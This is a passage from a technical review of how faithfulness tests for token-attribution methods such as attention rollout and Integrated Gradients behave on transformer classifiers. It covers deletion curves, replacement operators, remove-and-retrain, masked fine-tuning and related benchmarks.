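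Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment had favoured rollout over last-layer attention, but their transformer had only six layers, half as many as BERT-base. Biccari and colleagues found that rollout's rows grow more alike with depth, which could explain why rollout did better in the shallower model. Han and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, fit that explanation. Compared with BERT-base, rollout on DistilBERT trails last-layer attention by less on Amazon, Yelp and SST-2, and leads by more on IMDB (0.231 against 0.172) and AG News (0.316 against 0.218). The two models also differ in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

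### The upside-down ranking on SST-2

On SST-2, removing the tokens that rollout ranks lowest reduces the classifier's confidence more (0.373) than removing the tokens it ranks highest (0.329), so reversing the ranking would give a better deletion score.

The paper has no random baseline, but the two removal orders can stand in for one. Turning a random ranking upside down gives another random ranking, so random scores should do about equally well in both orders. Subtracting the least-relevant-first area from the most-relevant-first area should therefore give roughly zero for random scores and a positive number for useful ones. For rollout, the differences on the five models that Han and colleagues tested are:

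| Model | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.161 | 0.152 | −0.044 | 0.213 | 0.116 |
| DistilBERT | 0.126 | 0.130 | −0.006 | 0.141 | 0.175 |
| RoBERTa | −0.115 | −0.044 | −0.248 | 0.090 | −0.043 |
| GPT-2 | 0.105 | −0.062 | −0.088 | −0.037 | −0.004 |
| Llama-2 | −0.043 | −0.082 | −0.090 | −0.071 | −0.004 |

Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues' own method, has a positive difference of at least 0.19 in all 25 cases. Rollout's difference is positive in ten cases, eight of them on BERT and DistilBERT. On SST-2 it is negative for every model, and the gap is large for RoBERTa, where removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking causes a drop of 0.443, compared with only 0.195 for removing them from the top.

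Han and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Kancharla had seen rollout favour punctuation and function words in individual sentences. If rollout does this across the data set, most-relevant-first removal deletes commas and articles and leaves "wonderful" until late, while least-relevant-first removal deletes "wonderful" early. That would explain the reversal on SST-2, but not its absence on longer reviews with BERT.

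The GPT-2 and Llama-2 rows may not measure rollout. Rollout and last-layer attention have the same scores to three decimals on every data set for Llama-2, and on all but Amazon for GPT-2. Two different calculations shouldn't agree that closely. One possible cause is that the code reads the scores from the first position in the text, where BERT has its CLS token. GPT-2 and Llama-2 read from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself. Both methods would then give that token all the weight and leave the others tied at zero, so the order of their removal would depend on how the software breaks ties.

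### The cost of ignoring the category

Rollout's formula has no term for the predicted category, so its ranking should not depend on which category is being explained. Han and colleagues tested this by using each method to explain two different categories for the same text. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rollout and last-layer attention both scored 1.00 on all four review data sets with BERT. Rollout also scored 1.00 on the other models, apart from one value of 0.999. Six of the 12 methods in the main comparison scored below 0.05, which Han and colleagues count as a pass.

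A method that fails this test has a defect, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method works well. Two of the six methods that pass have the lowest most-relevant-first scores in the comparison, 0.061 and 0.054 on Amazon reviews.

Han and colleagues also ran the class-specific method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which gives a better idea of how much rollout loses by ignoring the category. The method multiplies the layers together as rollout does, but first weights the attention by gradients for the category. Averaged over the four review data sets, its most-relevant-first area is 0.456, compared with rollout's 0.319, and its least-relevant-first area is 0.107, compared with 0.199. Some of that improvement is probably unrelated to the category, because the method also traces relevance through parts of the network that rollout skips.

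### How Contrast-CAT got its scores

Han and colleagues wrote their paper to promote Contrast-CAT, which came first on every data set with BERT. Contrast-CAT compares the network's internal vectors for a text with those for a reference text that the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 of belonging to the same category. It does this with 30 reference texts, producing 30 attributions. It then runs a deletion test on each, discards those that don't score well above average, and averages the rest.

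The paper thus evaluates Contrast-CAT with nearly the same test that the method uses to choose its scores. Its average area on the four review data sets is 0.696 with the filtering step and 0.556 without it, which is not far above the 0.534 of the best rival, a masking method called TIS. The overlap matters little for the comparison with rollout, whose average of 0.319 is far below Contrast-CAT's with or without the filter.

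One of the rival methods, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, also looks faulty. On Amazon reviews it scores 0.054 under most-relevant-first and 0.707 under least-relevant-first. Reversing its ranking would give 0.707 and 0.054, slightly better than Contrast-CAT's 0.703 and 0.058. A ranking can't be that wrong by accident, and a sign error in the code is a plausible reason. Rollout doesn't use signed values, so this error probably didn't affect its scores, but Contrast-CAT's margins over its rivals need independent checking. The comparison also leaves out LIME and Integrated Gradients, so it can't show how rollout compares with them.

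### Restoring and removing words

Rollout did better in earlier experiments. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proposed a new version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They compared their version with rollout and other methods on seven text data sets, including SST-2, IMDB, tweets and dialogue.

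One test starts with a text of only "unknown" tokens and restores the original tokens from the highest score down. It measures the area under the curve of the correct category's probability, where higher is better. The other test starts with the full text and replaces tokens with "unknown", beginning with those whose scores are closest to zero. It measures the squared change in the classifier's raw output, where lower is better.

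| Scores | SST-2, restoring | SST-2, removing | IMDB, restoring | IMDB, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 | 2.16 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.708 | 1.65 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.738 | 1.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Rollout beat random scores in both tests on all seven text data sets. It beat last-layer attention on all seven in the removal test and on five in the restoring test. These results don't contradict the reversal on SST-2, because both of Ali and colleagues' tests keep the top-scored tokens longest, and neither measures the effect of removing them first.

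Rollout does much better in the removal test than in the restoring test. In the removal test, it covers 64% of the distance from random scores to the best method on SST-2 and 74% on IMDB, compared with only 20% and 24% in the restoring test. The removal test sorts tokens by the size of their scores and counts a change in either direction, so signs don't affect the result. In the restoring test, rollout can't hold back words that oppose the correct category, as methods with signed scores can. Its lack of negative scores therefore probably explains some of its weakness.

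### The polarity test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for signs. They argue that a faithful score should get two things right: how much a token matters, and whether it supports or opposes the prediction. Their test takes the token $t^*$ with the largest score, ignoring the sign, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the original prediction:

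$$\Delta = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } t^*)$$

If the token's score is positive, the probability should fall, making $\Delta$ positive, and if the score is negative, the probability should rise. A text counts as a violation when the score and $\Delta$ have opposite signs, and the test result is the share of texts that are violations.

Rollout never gives a negative score, so it violates the test whenever removing its top token makes the classifier more confident. The usual deletion measures can miss such errors because they remove many tokens at once. On one model, Liu and colleagues split examples into those that violated the test and those that didn't, and found that last-layer attention had almost the same sufficiency scores in both groups.

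Liu and colleagues used nine data sets, most of them text, but they tested rollout only on two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The tokens were words of the question and regions of the picture. For the text data sets they used older networks with a single attention layer, to which rollout doesn't apply. The results for the two transformers, averaged over three ways of removing tokens, are:

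| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.189 | 46.8% |
| Attention rollout | 0.073 | 0.190 | 43.4% |
| Last-layer attention | 0.136 | 0.150 | 45.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.120 | 0.139 | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.318 | 0.093 | 21.2% |

Rollout barely beats random scores on comprehensiveness and violations, and it matches them on sufficiency. Unlike rollout, Integrated Gradients produces signed scores, but the signs are evidently not always correct, because its violation rate is almost as high as rollout's. On the older networks, Integrated Gradients had a violation rate of only 9.5%.

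To test how much signs matter, Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by different parts of their gradients. On one set of image questions, attention alone had violations in 40% of cases. Multiplying by the gradient's sign lowered this to 27%, by its size without the sign to 25%, and by the full gradient to 6%. On AG News, the corresponding figures were 28%, 18%, 7% and 3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must be able to identify direction. In their results, however, multiplying by size alone helped at least as much as multiplying by sign alone, even though it leaves every score positive. This is plausibly because it ranks a more influential token first, and the most influential token usually supports the prediction.

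The test counts any rise in probability as a violation, however small, so a top token with almost no effect passes or fails more or less by chance. Rollout's 43.4% may therefore come as much from selecting unimportant tokens as from selecting tokens that lower the probability.

### Results outside text

Rollout's best deletion result comes from a study of silicon wafer inspection. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four image classifiers to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, which show the chips that failed. They explained a small vision transformer with rollout and the other three networks with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights regions of an image. Across 594 test images per network, rollout appeared to do much better, with a deletion AUC of 0.211 compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM.

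That comparison uses a different network for each explanation method, and a network that loses confidence quickly whatever the experimenter removes can produce a low deletion AUC. Jia and colleagues therefore ran other methods on the vision transformer too. On one trained copy, rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and random order 0.480. Over three copies, last-layer attention averaged 0.367 and rollout 0.211. Rollout was clearly informative on this network, and combining the layers helped. But RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the deletion metric, scored 0.093. RISE uses thousands of random masks and doesn't need access to the network's internals.

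Rollout's success also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. Jia and colleagues had set them to zero, the value of the empty background on a wafer map. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's deletion AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the other networks had the lowest score, 0.559. They suggest that a compact defect remains visible enough after blurring for the classifier to recognise it. On a second data set, photographs of manufactured objects, rollout scored 0.770, the worst of the four pairings, even when removed pixels were set to zero. RISE scored 0.656 on the same transformer.

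Ali and colleagues also tried rollout on handwritten digits divided into small patches. In the removal test, rollout scored 115.2, much worse than random order at 69.8, while last-layer attention scored 45.8.

In November 2026, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues tested rollout on models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity, in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They report the difference between the two removal orders, measured on the classifier's raw output, so random scores should again get about zero. Two of the models are left-to-right language models that read a list of gene names as text. Rollout scored 0.017 and −0.002 on them, about the same as random scores. On the third model, a transformer called scGPT that doesn't read from left to right, rollout scored 0.885 and random scores −0.008. The contrast fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning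 about left-to-right models. Integrated Gradients instead scored higher on the language models (1.160 and 0.068) than on scGPT (−1.576).

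## Inputs the model never saw: replacing, retraining and fine-tuning

In Jia and colleagues' wafer study, attention rollout lost its lead when the replacement operator changed. The same problem arises with text, where a drop in confidence after a deletion may reflect lost evidence or merely an unfamiliar input, and a deletion curve can't show which. Researchers have tried to rule out the second cause by choosing a better replacement operator or changing how they train the classifier.

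### Why an unfamiliar input is a problem

Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in a 2019 paper on image classifiers. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal consider it too weak. They argue that for a single trained classifier, the cause of the drop is obvious, because the experimenter replaced some tokens and the output changed. A classifier trained on data that included such inputs would be a different classifier.

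Their own argument starts from the idea that someone who reads that "gorgeous" mattered to a prediction expects to find out what the classifier learned about that word from its training data. But those data provide little guidance on kinds of input the classifier never saw. Its output on such inputs depends heavily on its random initial weights and on its designers' choices of architecture and training settings, which the reader wasn't asking about.

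Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. If an experimenter explains each prediction by replacing the word with MASK, the score is the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for MASK, which no training example contained. Suppose two training runs both give "gorgeous" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives MASK 0.30 and the other 0.70. The word then scores 0.65 in the first run and 0.25 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about it.

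Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations convey a different kind of information from what people expect. The argument applies equally to the deletion metrics, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Hase and colleagues leave the question of how much random starting weights influence explanations to later work. The dictionary example also ignores the fact that a real BERT's original training included some MASK tokens.

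### Five replacement operators

If some operators disturb a classifier less than others, experimenters should prefer those. Hase and colleagues compared five: blocking attention to the token (attention masking), replacing it with MASK, cutting it out (slicing out), setting its embedding to zeros (zeroing), and marginalising. Marginalising means filling the gap with likely words from a language model and averaging the classifier's predictions over ten such fillings.

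Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on SNLI, the sentence-pair task behind e-SNLI. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Because every operator removed the same share of the text, they attributed any extra loss of accuracy under one operator to the strangeness of the inputs it produced.

Attention masking and MASK replacement did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2 with BERT, zeroing lost up to 10.5 points more than MASK replacement. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

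That last result is surprising, because filling the gaps produces the most natural sentences. A difference in procedure may partly explain it. For the other four operators, the researchers made ten randomly reduced versions of each text and took the majority prediction. Marginalising is slow, so they used only one version. A majority vote can draw on words that any single version lacks, which gives the other operators an advantage. Filling a gap can also add false evidence, for example by turning "a … film" into "a terrible film".

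For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or MASK replacement. Most of the comparisons described so far used other methods, such as padding in Lu and Ma. The 2026 ICE study has since measured how much the choice of operator matters for language models.

### Showing the classifier incomplete texts in training

Hase and colleagues found that changing how the classifier is trained was more effective than any choice of operator. Their method, Counterfactual Training, uses each training text twice, once intact and once with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random, and keeps the original label for both. At 80% removal, a review that has lost "gorgeous" may still carry the label "positive". They argue that this need not teach the classifier mistakes, because a good classifier would predict the most likely label from the remaining words, with suitably lower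 confidence.

With this training, BERT's accuracy on reduced SNLI texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who plans to explain a classifier combine this training with attention masking, MASK replacement or slicing out.

They then tested explanation methods on classifiers with and without the extra training. Each method was limited to about 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation. LIME used 996 altered copies of the text, and Integrated Gradients used 498 steps from a MASK baseline. Attention masking removed tokens, both in LIME's copies and in the tests. The comprehensiveness scores below are in percentage points, averaged over cuts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

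| Data set | LIME, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | Search, ordinary | LIME, extra training | Integrated Gradients, extra training | Search, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 34.0 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 16.8 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 26.5 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 24.1 |
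| MultiRC | 39.8 | 15.5 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 11.8 | 27.0 |

LIME beats Integrated Gradients in every row, for both kinds of classifier, and also has a better sufficiency score in all ten comparisons. But the extra training shrinks its lead. The average gap falls from 29 points to 19 in comprehensiveness, and from about 18 points to 9 in sufficiency. LIME's comprehensiveness drops by 12 points on average, while Integrated Gradients' drops by less than 2.

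LIME's reliance on incomplete texts would explain the pattern. On an ordinary classifier, LIME can pick up the classifier's reactions to unfamiliar input, which raises its score on the test, and part of its lead in other studies may come from this. However, LIME keeps most of its lead in comprehensiveness on classifiers whose training included incomplete texts.

The search method in the table starts from ten random sets of tokens and repeatedly swaps one token for another, keeping a swap if it improves the test score. Because it optimises that score directly, it is better treated as an estimate of the upper limit than as a competing method. A much cruder search, which scores about 1,000 random sets on the test and keeps the best, still beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On BoolQ, the extra training lowered this cruder search's comprehensiveness by 24 points. Hase and colleagues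 argue that an unfamiliar input can easily push a classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1, so high scores are easier to find on classifiers without the extra training.

### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by removing the top-scored parts of every training image, training a new classifier on what remained, and testing it. They called the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The new classifier has seen damaged inputs throughout its training, so poor performance should mean that the removed parts carried information.

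Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking*, adapted ROAR to text and corrected a flaw that can make an accurate attribution look wrong. For the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an attribution may correctly identify "great" as the word the classifier relied on. After the experimenter masks "great" and retrains, the new classifier can learn to use "liked" instead and perform just as well. A high ROAR curve can therefore mean either that the attribution is wrong or that other words in the text carry the same information.

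Their version, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use the attribution method to score the tokens of every text, including the training texts.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Score the remaining tokens again with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and repeat until every token is masked.

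In the example, the second classifier relies on "liked", so a faithful method should score "liked" highly, and the next round will mask it. Madsen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs. Only four were informative, and all four carried the same signal. With a linear model's weights as the scores, Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the correct removal order, but plain ROAR did not.

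To turn the curve into one number, they compare it with the curve from masking random tokens. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance after masking the top-scored tokens, $b_i$ the performance after masking random ones, and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked. Then

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

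RACU, or "relative area between curves", is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and masking by attribution, divided by the area a method would get if its first removals destroyed all the useful information at once. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 at 0%, 50% and 100%, and masking by attribution gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The areas are 0.10 and 0.25, so RACU is 40%. Random attribution scores give a RACU of about 0, and a negative RACU means the attribution was worse than chance at finding the useful tokens.

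### Integrated Gradients by task and model

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base and an LSTM with an attention layer on eight data sets, with five training runs each. SST, like SST-2, contains film reviews. Anemia and Diabetes contain long hospital records, and the three bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions about them. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps from a zero baseline. The results are RACU percentages, where higher is better.

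| Data set | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, input × gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, attention | LSTM, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 3.1 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 7.6 | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | 18.7 | 36.5 | −13.9 |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 57.4 | 66.5 | 11.4 |
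| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 25.9 |

With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients does best on IMDB and SNLI and worst on all three bAbI tasks. Its score on SNLI falls from 56.7 with RoBERTa to −13.9 with the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that no single method can be recommended in general. Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which they consider rarely worthwhile.

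The negative result on bAbI-3 is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from about −77 to −10. Retraining also introduces its own error, because the attributions explain the correct category and the masks can therefore reveal it. If the experimenter masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports "negative", the word will remain mainly in positive reviews, as in "not bad at all". A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" means "positive", and its performance may rise. Madsen and colleagues saw such a rise on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa. They argue that this leak can make an attribution look less faithful than it is but never more faithful, so the poor bAbI results are less certain than the good ones on IMDB and SNLI.

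A more basic objection is that a retrained classifier is a different classifier. After the first round, the test no longer involves the model whose predictions someone wanted to understand, and the recursive version explains a series of models. Madsen and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a measure of how faithful a method is for an architecture on a task, with the confidence interval showing what to expect from any one trained model.

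Computation limits the method too, because every round needs attributions for the full training set. With 20,000 training reviews and LIME's default setting, one round would take 100 million runs of the classifier. Madsen and colleagues didn't test LIME. They also left out rollout, because of the computation it needs and because they would have had to choose a layer.

### Classifiers trained for testing

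In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar kept the recursive masking but dropped the retraining. They prepared the classifier for masked inputs once, during its normal fine-tuning. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens at random. The classifier therefore also trained on lightly masked texts, whereas Hase and colleagues had included only intact texts and texts with at least half their tokens removed.

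On average over 16 data sets, RoBERTa classified intact texts as well after masked fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. The researchers also masked every token, which left only the length of the text. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common category. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but ordinary ones did worse.

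Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares the classifier's internal vectors for masked texts with those for texts like its training data. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A pass means the test found no sign of an out-of-distribution input, which, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove that the input was familiar.

They could then run the deletion test on the classifier itself, without retraining. The table gives RACU in percent and repeats the Recursive ROAR results for comparison. "Unsigned" means that Integrated Gradients ranked tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring whether each token supported or opposed the category.

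| Scores | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

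On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients trailed the plain gradient by 16 points under Recursive ROAR, but here the two are level. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers were trained differently, but it strengthens the suspicion that retraining distorted some of the earlier results. Madsen and colleagues think gradient methods do better here partly because of the leak of the correct category.

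Ranking tokens by signed rather than absolute scores matters even more than the choice between these methods. On SST-2, it more than doubles Integrated Gradients' score. Signed results can exceed 100% because masking the supporting words first leaves the opposing ones, and the classifier then does worse than it would with no text. Methods that work by masking tokens do best on SST-2. Madsen and colleagues expected this because their classifiers can handle masks. They didn't test LIME or rollout on these classifiers.

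A company that hasn't yet trained its classifier can use masked fine-tuning, test explanations on the result and deploy that same classifier, so the objection to retrained models no longer applies. But the test covers only the fine-tuned classifier, so a company that already has a classifier can't learn anything about its existing one. Madsen and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because most people think about explanations only after training. Training with missing words may also make a classifier rely on more words than an ordinary classifier does, and its explanations would then reflect that difference.

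### F-Fidelity and the robustness of text classifiers

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, apply fine-tuning to a copy. The original classifier supplies the explanations, and a copy that has practised on inputs with up to 10% of their elements randomly removed takes the deletion test. To keep the test inputs similar to those in training, F-Fidelity removes only a random part of the top-scored tokens. For the top $s$ tokens in a text of $N$, it removes the share

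$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(0.5,\ \frac{0.1\,N}{s}\right)$$

In a text of 100 tokens, F-Fidelity removes a random five of the top 10. From the top 50 it removes a random ten, because half would be 25 and the limit is ten. It repeats the draw 50 times and averages the loss of accuracy. The random removals used in fine-tuning don't depend on any explanation, so the fine-tuned copy can't learn the correct category from the pattern of gaps, as it can under ROAR. The copy is still a different classifier, though, and Zheng and colleagues found that it agrees less often with the original when more tokens are masked in fine-tuning.

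The F-Fidelity paper compares metrics on explanations whose true order is known. These are versions of one attribution, from Integrated Gradients in the text experiments, made progressively worse by adding more random noise. A good metric should rank them by noise level. When the top-scored elements are removed, a correlation of −1 between the metric's ranking and the noise level is perfect. On one set of images, an ordinary deletion metric reached +0.81, so it tended to rank the noisier versions as better, while F-Fidelity reached −0.60. On text, the ordinary metric was nearly perfect, with −1.00 for an LSTM on SST-2 and −0.94 for a small transformer, compared with −1.00 for F-Fidelity on both.

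Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of text classifiers. When they set 10% of the pixels to zero, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 42%. Removing 10% of the tokens lowered the LSTM's accuracy on SST-2 from 82% to 80% and the transformer's from 81% to 73%. They recommend the simpler metrics for classifiers this robust, as many text classifiers are.

This result is encouraging for deletion tests on text, but the evidence is limited. The classifiers were small networks, not BERT, and distinguishing an attribution from a noisier copy of itself is much easier than deciding between LIME and Integrated Gradients. The result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that extra training changes scores by tens of points. LIME still scored better than Integrated Gradients in their experiments, so unfamiliar inputs seem to distort the size of deletion scores on text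 more than the methods' ranking.

### Masking until the prediction changes

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, are more sceptical. They want to rename the property that deletion tests measure "sensitivity to iterative masking", since a low score may come from the classifier and not from the explanation. In their test, Integrated Gradients ranks the tokens, and an "unknown" token replaces them one by one, from the top, until the predicted category changes. If this happens after $C_k$ of the $N_k$ tokens in text $k$, then for $K$ texts

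$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

A text whose category never changes counts as fully masked and contributes zero. In one example, the classifier gives the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 72%. Masking two more words raises it to 95%, so the fragment counts as a complete failure even though Integrated Gradients picked out sensible words.

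Crothers and colleagues ran the test on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks. Macro F1, a version of F1 that weights every category equally, measures how well these models classify intact texts.

| Task | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never changed, BERT | Never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
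| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Toxic comments, second set | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are equally accurate and the explanation method is the same, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. RoBERTa kept its prediction to the end of the deletions on 86% of the comments. About 91% of the comments are inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score reflects sensible behaviour. BERT changed its prediction on 91% of the comments, so in most cases it must have labelled an inoffensive comment toxic because of the "unknown" tokens.

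Crothers and colleagues then examined the classifiers' internal vectors. As they masked more tokens, the average vector moved away from the average for intact texts. On SST-2, where their texts had about 12 tokens, masking two tokens put many texts well outside the region of the training data. Each masked token moved longer comments less, but on average they had to mask about 70% of a Wikipedia comment before BERT's prediction changed. They infer that the prediction often changes because the text has become so unlike the training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by making masked texts familiar to the classifiers, as Hase and colleagues did.

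They also compare masking with adversarial attacks, small edits designed to make a classifier go wrong. In a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, an attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed BERT's prediction from world news to business news. Masking "vote" had the same effect. The item is about world news in all three versions, so a classifier that loses its prediction this quickly is fragile, but it gets a better fidelity score as a result.

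Crothers and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples had no consistent effect on faithfulness scores, although earlier research had suggested that it raises them. For BERT on the second set of toxic comments, this training raised fidelity on ordinary texts from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. On SST-2, fidelity hardly changed.

They advise using masking scores to compare explanations of one classifier, but never to compare classifiers. The first half is less well supported than they suggest. If masked texts are as strange as their measurements indicate, the scores of two explanation methods on one classifier also depend partly on how the classifier responds to strange texts, and that response may favour one of the methods.

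### Replacement operators in a breast-scan study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how an operator can hide the differences between explanations. The researchers explained a vision transformer that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan in four ways: making them blacker than any real pixel, making them whiter than any real pixel, setting them to the scan's darkest value, and blocking attention to them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient rollout is a version of attention rollout that weights attention by gradients for the category, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

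| Scores | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white patches and with the darkest value, and the two tie under attention masking. The differences between them are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the operator decides which method is better. The operator's effect is much clearer when the methods are compared with random order. With black patches, HiResCAM does slightly worse than random order, and even the best method beats random order by only 0.009. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats random order by 0.095 and the best methods beat it by 0.176.

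A classifier that ignored its input would have an average confidence of one third across three categories. The scores for black patches are all close to that, which suggests that the first few black patches disrupted the classifier's predictions so much that the order of the rest hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues also blame out-of-distribution inputs, and like Hase and colleagues they recommend attention masking.

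Poolpol and colleagues tested plain attention rollout only with that operator. It scored 0.413, clearly better than random order and about the same as last-layer attention at 0.407. The gradient version did much better, at 0.336, but its score worsened to 0.409 when they averaged its maps over the three categories, which removed the differences between them. On these scans, most of the gradient version's advantage over plain rollout therefore comes from information about the category. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covers a single model, so the result may not carry over to text.

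## Why scores from different models cannot be compared: normalized AOPC

Crothers and colleagues warned against comparing classifiers by their masking scores, because classifiers react differently to inputs unlike their training data. Edin and colleagues give another reason that would hold even if every masked text resembled the training data. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking of a text's words can reach depend on how the classifier combines those words. A perfect ranking for one classifier can therefore score below a flawed ranking for another.

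### Two linear models

Edin and colleagues start with two toy models. Each reads four features, which are 1 when present and 0 when absent:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

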